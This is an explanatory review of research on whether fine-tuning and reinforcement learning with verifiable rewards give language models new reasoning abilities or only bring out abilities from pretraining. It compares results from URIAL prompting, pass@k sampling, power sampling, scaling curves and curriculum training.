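$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_{m} P(\text{pattern } m)\, P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pattern } m)$$

In experiments on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, reinforcement learning changed how often the model used each pattern, while each pattern's success rate often stayed about the same. Suppose one pattern works 80% of the time and another 20%. A model that uses the better one in 10% of its attempts will get 26% right. If it uses the better one in 90%, it will get 74% right without having improved at either. The shift from words to code that Shao and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a real example of this.

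This account works for patterns that the base model sometimes chooses. It is harder to explain why training promotes some tokens that the base model would hardly ever choose. At the strongly changed positions in DAPO's answers, about 5% of the trained model's first choices had a probability below 1% in the base model. For SimpleRL, the figure was almost zero. Meng and colleagues caution that these rare promotions may matter for the improvement in reasoning, since they are more common in the stronger models.

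If the same 5% share holds for the 280 tokens that brought the base model to DAPO's level, about 14 tokens in each answer were ones the base model would choose less than 1% of the time. The base model would have less than a 1 in 10 billion chance per attempt of producing a solution that needed even five of them. Other correct solutions might need none, but a comparison that follows only the trained model's answers can't detect them.

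## Prompting and repeated sampling of the untouched base model

Researchers have to let a base model write whole answers to find out which correct solutions it can produce by itself. Some have looked for a prompt that improves its answers. Others have sampled hundreds of answers to each problem and counted the correct ones. Neither method changes the weights, so post-training can't explain the model's successes.

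### A prompt with three examples

Lin and colleagues followed their token comparison with a prompt they called URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment". If training mostly changes an assistant's style, a few examples of that style should have much the same effect. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and goes unchanged in front of every question. It opens with a system prompt, a set of general instructions that describes the assistant as helpful, honest and free to decline controversial requests. Three questions with answers follow:

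- A user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer sympathises, declines and suggests reporting the theft.
- A detective wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The answer lists six lawful techniques.
- A user asks about common types of renewable energy. The answer describes five.

An ordinary example might answer the last question with "solar energy, wind energy" and a few more items. Lin and colleagues rewrote such answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a greeting, a numbered list explaining each item, and a friendly closing line.

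They tested the prompt on 1,000 instructions: 800 ordinary requests and 200 that tried to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4 graded answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the others for safety. The table shows the averages over all six grades. The plain template only marks where the question ends and the answer begins.

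| Base model | Plain template | URIAL | Developer's fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

GPT-4 scored 4.80. On the two stronger base models, URIAL did slightly better than the developers' fine-tuning. Human judges compared answers to 100 of the instructions and called most pairs a tie (71% for Mistral-7b and 75% for Llama-2-70b). When they had a preference, they chose URIAL about twice as often as the fine-tuned model.

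The URIAL experiment is a stricter version of the LIMA experiment. It uses about 1,000 tokens of examples and instructions instead of 750,000, and it includes the comparison with the base model that the LIMA paper lacked. Llama-2-7b's factuality grade rose from 3.14 to 4.16 with URIAL, although the prompt contains no facts about most of the questions. Unless GPT-4 gave higher grades because the answers were presented more neatly, the facts that raised the grade came from pretraining.

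URIAL did poorly on coding and mathematics, and the paper suggests that such tasks may still need fine-tuning. The paper's evidence therefore covers ordinary conversation much better than reasoning.

### Where the prompt falls short

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), who had earlier fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the longest Alpaca responses, tested URIAL more widely in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* Their main test was MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's first answer and then its answer to a follow-up question, each out of 10.

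| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, fine-tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Across nine base models, URIAL outscored the fine-tuned version on the first turn only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It scored lower on the second turn with all nine, partly because its examples contain no follow-up questions. When the researchers extended the three examples to two turns each, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the fine-tuned version's 7.73.

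Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings, greedy decoding with a penalty on repeated tokens. With those settings and no prompt, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, against 7.00 with URIAL. This makes URIAL less impressive as a method but supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the model gave reasonable answers without any examples.

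Scores from prompting also levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, whereas scores from fine-tuning on the same data kept rising up to 4,000. That could mean that fine-tuning teaches something a prompt can't, or that a prompt has too little influence on the model to bring out everything it can do. So a successful prompt is good evidence that the base model already has an ability, but the model may still have it when prompting fails.

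### Following instructions with hardly any instruction

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, examined what it takes to get a base model to answer requests. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's responses with the prompts deleted, so the model saw good responses but not the requests they answered. A GPT-based judge still preferred it to a normally fine-tuned model in 43.3% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4% of comparisons against the same fine-tuned model.

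The training had not shown the model how requests and responses belong together, so the base model must already have represented that relationship. A separate test supports this. For 80.4% of pairs, the base model gave a higher probability to the right response to a request than to the right response to some other request, compared with 77.4% for the fine-tuned model. The base model's difficulty was that it gave quite different kinds of documents a higher probability than either response.

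Narrow training had a similar effect. After fine-tuning on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems, the model won 23.7% of comparisons on general requests, and after 571 poems it won 22.9%. After training on chess games, however, it answered almost everything with chess moves.

These experiments change the weights, but a third one doesn't. The researchers wrote three rules by hand and multiplied the resulting probabilities with those of the base model at every step:

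- The end of the response becomes more probable as the response gets longer.
- Fifteen particular tokens get a fixed increase or decrease. Words such as "I" and "should" become less likely, for example, because they often led the base model to refuse needlessly.
- Tokens that have already appeared in the response become less likely.

Llama-2-7B with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons against the fine-tuned model. It clearly lost, but it won ten times as often as the base model, even though the rules contain no information about any topic.

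Hewitt and colleagues ran this experiment because, as they pointed out, the small share of shifted tokens reported by Lin and colleagues doesn't show that the change is simple. A weak chess engine may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but getting the other 5% right is very hard. The three rules are better evidence of simplicity, at least for a basic level of instruction following. Nobody has shown that anything so simple produces the gains of reasoning training.

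### Hundreds of attempts at each problem

To study reasoning, Yue and colleagues used repeated sampling instead of prompting. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to versions that a separate project, SimpleRLZoo, had trained from them. SimpleRLZoo used GRPO on problems from GSM8K and MATH and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues also included two RLVR models with high AIME scores, and compared models on programming and on questions about images.

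The mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024 and included Minerva, a set of quantitative problems. Both models in each pair used the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6, and wrote between 128 and 1,024 answers to each problem. The prompt contained no worked examples, so if anything the experiment understates what the base models could do.

With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. The two trained models with high AIME scores started nearly 30% ahead on AIME 2024, but they eventually lost that lead too. Programming and image questions showed the same pattern.

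### How the curves can cross

Training can make a model better at some problems and worse at others. Suppose a base model solves half the problems in a benchmark 20% of the time and the other half 0.5% of the time. After training, it solves the easier half 90% of the time and the harder half never.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 4 | 31% | 50% |
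| 16 | 52% | 50% |
| 64 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 86% | 50% |

The trained model can't solve more than 50% of the problems, however many attempts it has. The base model overtakes it at the thirteenth attempt, by which point it has solved nearly all the easier problems and a few of the harder ones. The trained model is therefore the better choice for a user who wants one answer, while the base model is better for someone who can check 256.

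Real models show a milder version of this. On Minerva, after training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had more problems that it almost always solved and fewer that it solved occasionally, but also more that it never solved.

The size of the loss depends on the training run. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

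| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |
| Reinforce++ (another algorithm) | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |

These numbers support a weaker claim than the paper's general statement that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at large $k$. All six algorithms tested ended slightly above the base model on MATH500 at $k = 256$, and three matched or slightly exceeded it on Omni-MATH. In the GRPO run, coverage fell by several points only as training continued. The results fit the view that RLVR adds little or nothing to the set of problems a model can solve in 256 attempts, but it doesn't always shrink that set.

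### Which problems, and by what reasoning

If training gave models new abilities, the trained models should solve problems that the base models never do. Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once before training and 19 after, all of them among the original 23. On 51 consecutive programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

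These figures would mean little if many of the correct answers were lucky, so the researchers read the chains of thought behind the correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model wrote at least one correct chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25.

For AIME 2024, the researchers removed problems that the model sometimes got right without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. The base model solved seven of these in fewer than 5% of attempts. The researchers set aside one whose chain of reasoning skipped steps, and found at least one correct chain for five of the other six. The trained model had a correct chain for four of its six hardest problems. On the 18 problems, the two models' curves still followed much the same pattern as before.

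Whether a chain of thought is correct can be hard to judge, even when the final answer is right. In one problem, the paper prints a base model answer as correct despite two arithmetic errors. The problem gives the number of people in a town of 900 who own each of four things, and how many own exactly two or exactly three of them, and asks how many own all four. The model's first two attempts end in impossible equations. Its last uses the right formula, but puts the sum of the four totals at 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. These errors cancel out, giving the correct answer of 73. Another printed answer, about filling a grid with digits, has no such errors. A strict reader might therefore count fewer correct chains than the authors did, though the method in the first answer is sound.

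### Distillation raised the whole curve

A comparison with distillation suggests that pass@k at large $k$ does not always favour base models over their trained versions. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version trained with RLVR, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought. The distilled model's curve was well above the base model's at every $k$, and they conclude that the teacher had supplied reasoning patterns that the student lacked.

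This is a useful control because it shows that the test can detect a gain. However, it is a single distilled model, and the curve would rise whether distillation added new patterns or made old ones much more likely. For example, a problem that the base model would solve once in 100,000 attempts looks unsolvable at $k = 1024$, and the curve would rise if distillation raised that chance to one in ten. Even under that explanation, distillation made such rare successes common and RLVR did not.

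### Sampling the answers the model finds most probable

Repeated sampling needs a checker to pick out the right answer. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get better single answers from a base model without using a checker. They started from the idea that RLVR only sharpens the base model's distribution, making its probable answers more probable. If so, one could sharpen the distribution directly and skip the training.

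They sampled from what they call the power distribution, which gives each complete answer $y$ a probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

With $\alpha = 4$, an answer twice as probable as another under the base model becomes 16 times as probable. The approach assumes that answers to which a model assigns higher probability are more often correct.

Lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately, without regard to what comes afterwards, so it does not produce the power distribution. Suppose a model begins a problem with method A 40% of the time and then always writes the same solution. The other 60% of the time, it begins with method B and writes one of three solutions, each with an overall chance of 20%. Sampling from the power distribution would choose A about 84% of the time, because A leads to the most probable complete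 solution, whereas a correspondingly low temperature would choose B about 84% of the time, because B is the more probable first step.

Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, since that would require adding up all possible answers. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics. The model writes a block of text. The program then picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything from there on, and compares the old and new versions. If ordinary sampling produces the rewrite, the program accepts it with probability

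$$\min\left\{1, \left(\frac{p_{\text{base}}(y_{\text{new}} \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y_{\text{old}} \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right\}$$

It therefore always accepts a more probable version. With $\alpha = 4$, it accepts a version half as probable as the current one about one time in eight. After several such rounds, the model writes the next block and the process repeats.

The authors report that single answers from this method nearly matched GRPO on MATH500 and could beat it on programming problems and general requests, which the GRPO models had not been trained on. With several samples, their method solved clearly more problems than GRPO. One of their three models, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, had already been through post-training, so its results are weaker evidence about base models.

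A later test was much less favourable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used the same method with its original settings on newer models and compared it with versions of those models that they had trained with GRPO. All figures are for single answers.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
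| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning, depending on the model. On AIME it brought no consistent gain, and the one clear improvement, on AIME 2025, only matched greedy decoding. The share of AIME answers that ended in repetition also rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repeated text is highly probable under a language model, so a method that favors probable text will sometimes produce repetition instead of a correct solution.

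Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the models Karan and Du used, started from a very low score with its default prompt in the work on random rewards, so a better sampling method could improve it more. But the 2026 results count against the strong form of the sharpening idea. If reinforcement learning only favoured the base model's most probable answers, power sampling should have come much closer to matching its results.

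Zhang and colleagues had more success with a very small prompt. Their GRPO model began its answers with "Alright", and making the untouched Qwen3-4B base model begin with the same word raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%. Reinforcement learning had raised it to 19.3%, so one word recovered 35% of the gain. The rest of the gain seems to depend on decisions later in the answer, and rules that inserted words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of those decisions.

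### A cheap prompt and an expensive search

A prompt like URIAL adds about 1,000 tokens to a request and gives the user one answer that is ready to use. Drawing 256 samples takes 256 times as much computation, and the user must then choose among the answers. If the model succeeds 0.5% of the time, only one or two of them are likely to be right, and a majority vote will almost certainly pick a wrong one. The user needs a checker, such as a programmer's full set of tests, but a student who wants the answer to a problem usually doesn't have one. RLVR uses a checker during training, and the model no longer needs it afterwards.

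Power sampling is somewhere in between. It needs no checker, but with the settings that Zhang and colleagues used, an answer that fills all the blocks requires generating roughly 40 times as much text as an ordinary one. Newer versions need less computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on positions where the model is uncertain.

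Repeated sampling takes more computation than prompting, but it gives clearer evidence of what pretraining supplied. A prompt gives the model new text, so a sceptic can ask how much the model learned from it. With repeated sampling, the base model writes every answer and the checker only picks one, which takes eight bits of information for 256 samples. A correct and well-reasoned answer among the samples is therefore hard to attribute to anything but pretraining. Repeated sampling shows less about usefulness, because a model that needs 256 attempts is of little help to most people.

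### Is one success in 256 an ability?

The most obvious objection to Yue and colleagues is that some of the base model's correct answers are lucky guesses. They respond with their programming results, which are convincing, and with a hand check of the model's reasoning. The check covers only a few dozen problems, but the reasoning would have to be flawed very often for lucky guesses to account for the whole effect.

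A deeper objection concerns the word "ability". Nobody would say that a student can do integrals if one attempt in 256 comes out right. The paper's response is that pass@k is meant to find the limits of what a model can reach, not to measure how useful it is. That use is defensible, but it makes the result depend on the number of attempts allowed. In the worked example, suppose that the trained model solves the harder problems once in 2,000 attempts instead of never. At $k = 256$ it reaches 56%, still far behind the base model's 86%. At $k = 10{,}000$ both models are close to 100%. An ability that seems lost at 256 attempts may therefore only have become rarer.

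The trained models may also fall behind merely because their answers are less varied. RLVR makes a model more confident, so its 256 attempts resemble one another more than the base model's do. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. The trained model then did slightly better at large $k$ but remained behind, so they conclude that lower variety explains only part of the loss. But more random wording may not restore different methods, so the experiment doesn't rule out a loss of variety in the reasoning itself.

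The problems the trained model solves are almost all ones the base model can also solve, but the trained model could reach those answers by methods the base model never uses. The paper's evidence against this possibility is its perplexity test, which covered two problems. Its broader claim, that all the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model, therefore rests on much less evidence than its claim about which problems the models can solve.

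These results are for models after a particular amount of training. When the researchers let the model make 32 attempts at each training problem instead of eight, its coverage improved slightly, but the base model still overtook it. They left open whether much larger training runs would change that.

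## Adding more training and scoring against correct answers

If later training teaches a model only a format, then once the model has learned that format, more examples or more rounds of reinforcement learning should add little to its score on questions with correct answers. Several groups have tested this by continuing to add training.

### Imitating ChatGPT

In 2023, some developers of open models fine-tuned them on ChatGPT's answers and claimed that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They collected ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA models (7 and 13 billion) on them. Their largest training set had 150 million tokens, about 200 times as much text as LIMA's.

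On 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But accuracy on tests of academic knowledge, factual recall and programming stayed flat or fell below the base model's, no matter how much imitation data the researchers added.

The models had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also wrote a list 13% of the time before training and 81% of the time after training on all 150 million tokens. A second ChatGPT response to the same prompts was a list 83% of the time. When the researchers asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, their best imitation model gave a confident overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

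More specific training data had a different effect. The researchers trained instead on 6,000 trivia questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of a benchmark called Natural Questions. The table shows accuracy on that benchmark, on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-written trivia | 22% | 27% |

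Gudibande and colleagues concluded that pretraining is the main source of a model's abilities and that fine-tuning trains the model to extract what it knows. The conversation results fit this well. The trivia results could mean that the models learned facts from the 6,000 answers, but the models may also have learned to reply in a few words, which helps because the benchmark counts only exact matches. The drop after training on conversations may not be a loss of knowledge either, since the researchers suspect a mismatch between the chatty training data and the benchmark. Scoring against correct answers removes the effect of a judge's taste, but an answer's format can still affect the score.

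### A curve for fine-tuning data

Raghavendra and colleagues did the most systematic test of the idea that gains stop early. They took base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families and fine-tuned them on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples of a task, or until the data ran out. They found that the score $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ as a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

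The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. Multiplying the number of examples by ten multiplies the score by $10^{1/b}$, so extra data helps more when $b$ is smaller. The table gives the reported values of $b$ for Llama-3-8B and the resulting effect of ten times as much data.

| Task | Test | Examples available | $b$ | Score with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 7,500 | 7.66 | × 1.35 |
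| Questions that need two facts | SubQA | 2,700 | 7.77 | × 1.34 |
| Instruction following, Conifer data | IFEval | 5,000 | 11.90 | × 1.21 |
| Instruction following, Dolly data | IFEval | 15,000 | 21.12 | × 1.12 |
| Programming | HumanEval+ | 10,000 | 23.43 | × 1.10 |

In mathematics, $a$ is 19.47, so the curve gives 35.5% with 100 examples, 48.0% with 1,000 and 62.4% with all 7,500. The score was still rising when the data ran out. In programming, the curve rises only from 33% to 36% between 100 and 1,000 examples, so the claim that a small training set is enough is much closer to true there.

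The formula describes only the range that the researchers tested. It gives a score of zero for an untrained model, which is wrong, and a mathematics score above 100% beyond about 280,000 examples. The fit is also looser on some tasks. For questions that need two facts, the formula gives 28% at 1,000 examples, while the model scored 36%, though that test had only 100 questions.

The base model made a bigger difference than the data. With 1,000 mathematics examples, the fitted curves give an accuracy of about 15% for Llama-2-7B and about 61% for Llama-2-70B. The curves for different base models did not cross, so a model that started ahead on a task stayed ahead. A supporter of the 2023 hypothesis would expect this, but not that the curves would keep rising with more examples.

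### The judge and the answer key

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task itself. They scored both copies against the correct answers, then had GPT-4o pick the better response using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper.

| | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Two-fact questions (SubQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, LIMA examples | 14.7% | 21% |
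| Accuracy, task examples | 46.5% | 36% |
| Judge preferred the LIMA model | 84.4% | 20% |
| Judge preferred the task model | 0.24% | 57% |
| Judge preferred neither | 14.2% | 23% |

In the mathematics column, the two accuracies imply that the task model was right and the LIMA model wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems. GPT-4o, the judge, preferred the task model on only 0.24%, so it almost never chose the right answer over the wrong one. The task model wrote in the terse layout of its training data, a chain of small questions and answers followed by a marker and a number, and the judge evidently favored the LIMA model's chatbot style. On the two-fact questions, the judge's preferences did agree with the answer key.

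This result shows that preference scores can't substitute for accuracy in mathematics, at least with this judge and this prompt. It undermines the LIMA paper's inference from preferences to a model's capabilities, but not its finding that people liked LIMA's answers to chat prompts. It provides little evidence about how many examples a model needs, because both copies trained on 1,000.

### Formatting errors and reasoning errors

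To find out what the extra examples improved, the researchers collected wrong answers from Llama-3 models before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100, 1,000 and all available examples. GPT-4o checked each one for errors in formatting and reasoning and, in mathematics, in arithmetic. An answer could have more than one kind of error.

As they had reported, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples while reasoning errors kept falling. For Llama-3-8B, the total number of mistakes also correlated more closely with reasoning errors ($r^2$ of 0.98 in mathematics and 0.99 on two-fact questions) than with formatting errors (0.93 and 0.83). An $r^2$ of 1 would mean that one number predicts the other perfectly.

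These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-4o examined only wrong answers, so each additional problem a model solves leaves one fewer answer in which to find a reasoning error, whatever caused the improvement. The comparison also covers only four versions of each model. The early plateau in formatting errors is more informative, because it means most of the later improvement came from something other than following the required layout.

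That something need not be new reasoning, as Raghavendra and colleagues concede. Two features of their set-up make it hard to rule out that the models only learned to apply reasoning they already had:

- They tested every model without worked examples in the prompt, so that such examples would not add to the gains. The base model's scores are therefore for the conditions in which base models do worst. They also did not sample many answers per problem, which would have revealed how many problems the base model could sometimes solve.
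- More examples also meant more training. Every model made three passes through its data, in batches of 2, 8 or 16 examples depending on the size of the set. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that is about 150 updates of the weights with 100 examples, 375 with 1,000 and 1,400 with 7,500. Part of the gain could come from practice rather than from anything in the additional examples.

The power law refutes the claim that a small training set is enough to reach peak performance on any task, but the steady rise is equally consistent with eliciting existing abilities and learning new ones. The same paper's experiment with news events tests learning more directly, though it tests facts rather than reasoning. In 2026, Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much information the extra examples contain.

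### Reinforcement learning for 450 steps

Reinforcement learning lets researchers add training without adding worked solutions. In the 450-step GRPO run on Omni-MATH, Yue and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on the 2,000 problems it was training on. The table compares those scores with its scores on unseen problems.

| Steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, unseen problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@256, unseen problems |
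|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

With 128 problems per step, the model had seen each training problem about ten times by step 150. Up to then it had improved by about the same amount on the training problems and on unseen ones. Over the next 300 steps it gained another 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the unseen ones. About four fifths of the later gain therefore did not carry over, and the model was probably memorising how to answer the training problems.

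Surprisingly, pass@256 fell even on the problems used for training, by 2.9 points, or 58 of the 2,000. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time, and that problem then contributes nothing to the update. Updates from easier problems still change the weights, and can make the rare solution disappear.

On unseen problems, the model improved quickly at first and little after that, much as the elicitation view predicts. But it had only 2,000 problems to train on and saw each of them 29 times, so it may have stopped improving for lack of new material.

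Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a similar early burst followed by a slower gain in a smaller model. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and examined its internal activity at 13 points during training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into many separate features, some of which respond to recognisable things such as a paragraph break. Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the marks around formulas and the beginnings of new steps. About 86% of the total strengthening took place within the first 50 training steps.

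To check that these features mattered, the researchers artificially strengthened them in the model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required wrapper rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% reached with reinforcement learning. Accuracy regardless of formatting changed only modestly, so the early gain came mostly from presenting answers so that the checker could find them.

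Du and colleagues then continued training for another 2,000 steps after this apparent plateau, and accuracy with formatting ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The improvement at least goes beyond formatting, and it would not have appeared in a short run.

To check whether training had added a new ability, they picked 29 GSM8K problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before training and right after it, using greedy decoding. The base model could already solve all 29 within 64 samples, and on average 23.5% of its attempts succeeded. Because this test used a different model, it does not explain the 10.8-point gain from the longer run.

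### Much longer runs

The best-known claim that longer training changes what reinforcement learning adds comes from *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues. Its full title says that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". Du and colleagues and the 2026 study of curriculum learning discussed below both cite it as the leading challenge to Yue and colleagues.

A separate report from the chip company NVIDIA, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes such a run. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took about 16,000 GPU hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs.

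The main obstacle to training for so long is that the model becomes overconfident. Its attempts at a problem become so similar that they all succeed or all fail, which leaves the algorithm nothing to compare. To counter this, NVIDIA's researchers sampled at a high temperature, skipped problems that the model always or never solved, and added a small penalty for moving away from a reference model. They periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model so that the penalty would not keep pulling the model back towards its starting point.

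The last step matters for the dispute because Yue and colleagues attribute the limits of RLVR partly to how closely the model stays to what it learned in pretraining. When they added a fixed penalty ten times as heavy to their own training, pass@1 hardly changed but pass@128 dropped a lot.

In NVIDIA's run, average pass@1 improved by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming, 25.1% on science, 18.1% on instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The gain on puzzles was the largest, but the researchers generated the training and validation puzzles from the same 96 kinds of task.

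These figures can't show that reinforcement learning went beyond a base model. Training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, so it was not a base model. Both sides also expect a gain in pass@1, so only a gain at large $k$ would count against Yue and colleagues.

*h1* (2025) reports new reasoning paths on long tasks "even at very high *pass@k*". Its method joins short problems into chains, rewards only the final result, and uses a curriculum of training tasks that get harder in stages.

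Starting with short chains gives the model enough successes for training to begin. If a model solves each link half the time, it completes a chain of ten in about one attempt in a thousand, so all eight attempts in a group nearly always fail. With one link, half the attempts succeed.

But long chains also make pass@k harder to interpret. A model that solves each link half the time would complete 20 links about once in a million attempts, so its pass@1024 would be about 0.1%. If training raised its success on each link to 95%, it would complete the chain 36% of the time, and its pass@1024 would be essentially 100%. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, that is a new ability. But the model could already solve every link, and training only made it more reliable. So a gain at very large $k$ separates learning from elicitation much less well on long tasks than on a single competition problem.

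### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, aimed directly at the problems on which all attempts fail. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds, each with three steps:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each of about 1,950 training problems, under three random seeds, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
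2. A stronger model writes detailed solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the trained model solves very rarely or not at all. The researchers fine-tune the model on these.
3. The model goes through ordinary GRPO on problems from a chosen range of difficulty.

The second step should give the model some chance of success on problems where it had almost none, so that the third step has correct answers to reinforce. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The table gives some of the scores behind these averages.

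| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 94.1% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 12.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |

Across the five models, the starting versions left 538 test problems unsolved in 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 others that the starting versions had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

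Yue and colleagues did not find this pattern in ordinary RLVR, but the result is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does on its own, because each model also trained on 60 to 103 solutions from a stronger teacher model over the three rounds. Yue and colleagues accept that distillation can extend what a model can solve, and LIMO shows how much a few hundred good solutions can do. Cai and colleagues compare three versions of each model, but none was trained on the teacher's solutions without the reinforcement learning that followed, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from the teacher.

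The models' starting points are a second problem. At least three of the five "base" models had already been through post-training, two as instruction-tuned models and one as a distilled reasoning model. Some also started surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at pass@1 here, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 20.0% for a model of that name. When a model starts that low, some of the gain could come from better formatting or prompting. The paper's tables also give two different pass@1 scores for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 after the curriculum, 63.9% and 46.1%, so the pass@256 figures are safer to use.

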